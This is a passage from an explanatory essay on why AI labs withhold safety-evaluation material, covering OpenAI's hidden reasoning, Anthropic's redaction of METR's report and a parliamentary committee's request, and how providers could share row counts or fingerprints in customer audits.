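Anthropic's announcement gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing resources or training. Privacy is a third reason, since raw logs can contain customers' documents and messages. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

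When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it also cited competitive advantage as a reason to hide the raw reasoning. Another argument was that reasoning is more useful for monitoring if the developer doesn't train it to be presentable. Showing raw reasoning to every user could expose them to unsuitable content, and competitors could use it to train their own models. Giving only a few assessors access, as in Transluce's pilot, avoids most of these problems.

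The British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's October assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White calls the redacted material commercially sensitive and accepts that redaction makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

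The committee's chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepts that there is a case for not publishing the material, but argues that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence, and asks for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's distinction between publishing the material and sharing it in confidence is a good one, but every new reader adds some risk of a leak, and a committee may lack the expertise to interpret evidence that METR itself found ambiguous.

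These reasons are weaker for the records in an ordinary customer audit. A company already has its own contract register, so showing it which rows reached the model reveals none of the provider's secrets and no other customer's data. Providers may have a better reason to hide the text of web search results, which belongs to other publishers, and security filters that attackers could learn to avoid.

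Even then, a provider could share some facts about the hidden text. For each result, it could report the number of characters or rows before and after every cut, whether a second model had rewritten the text, and a fingerprint of what entered the context. By comparing the row counts before and after a cut, the manager's company could learn that 40 contracts had gone missing on the provider's side, without reading anything the provider wants to protect.
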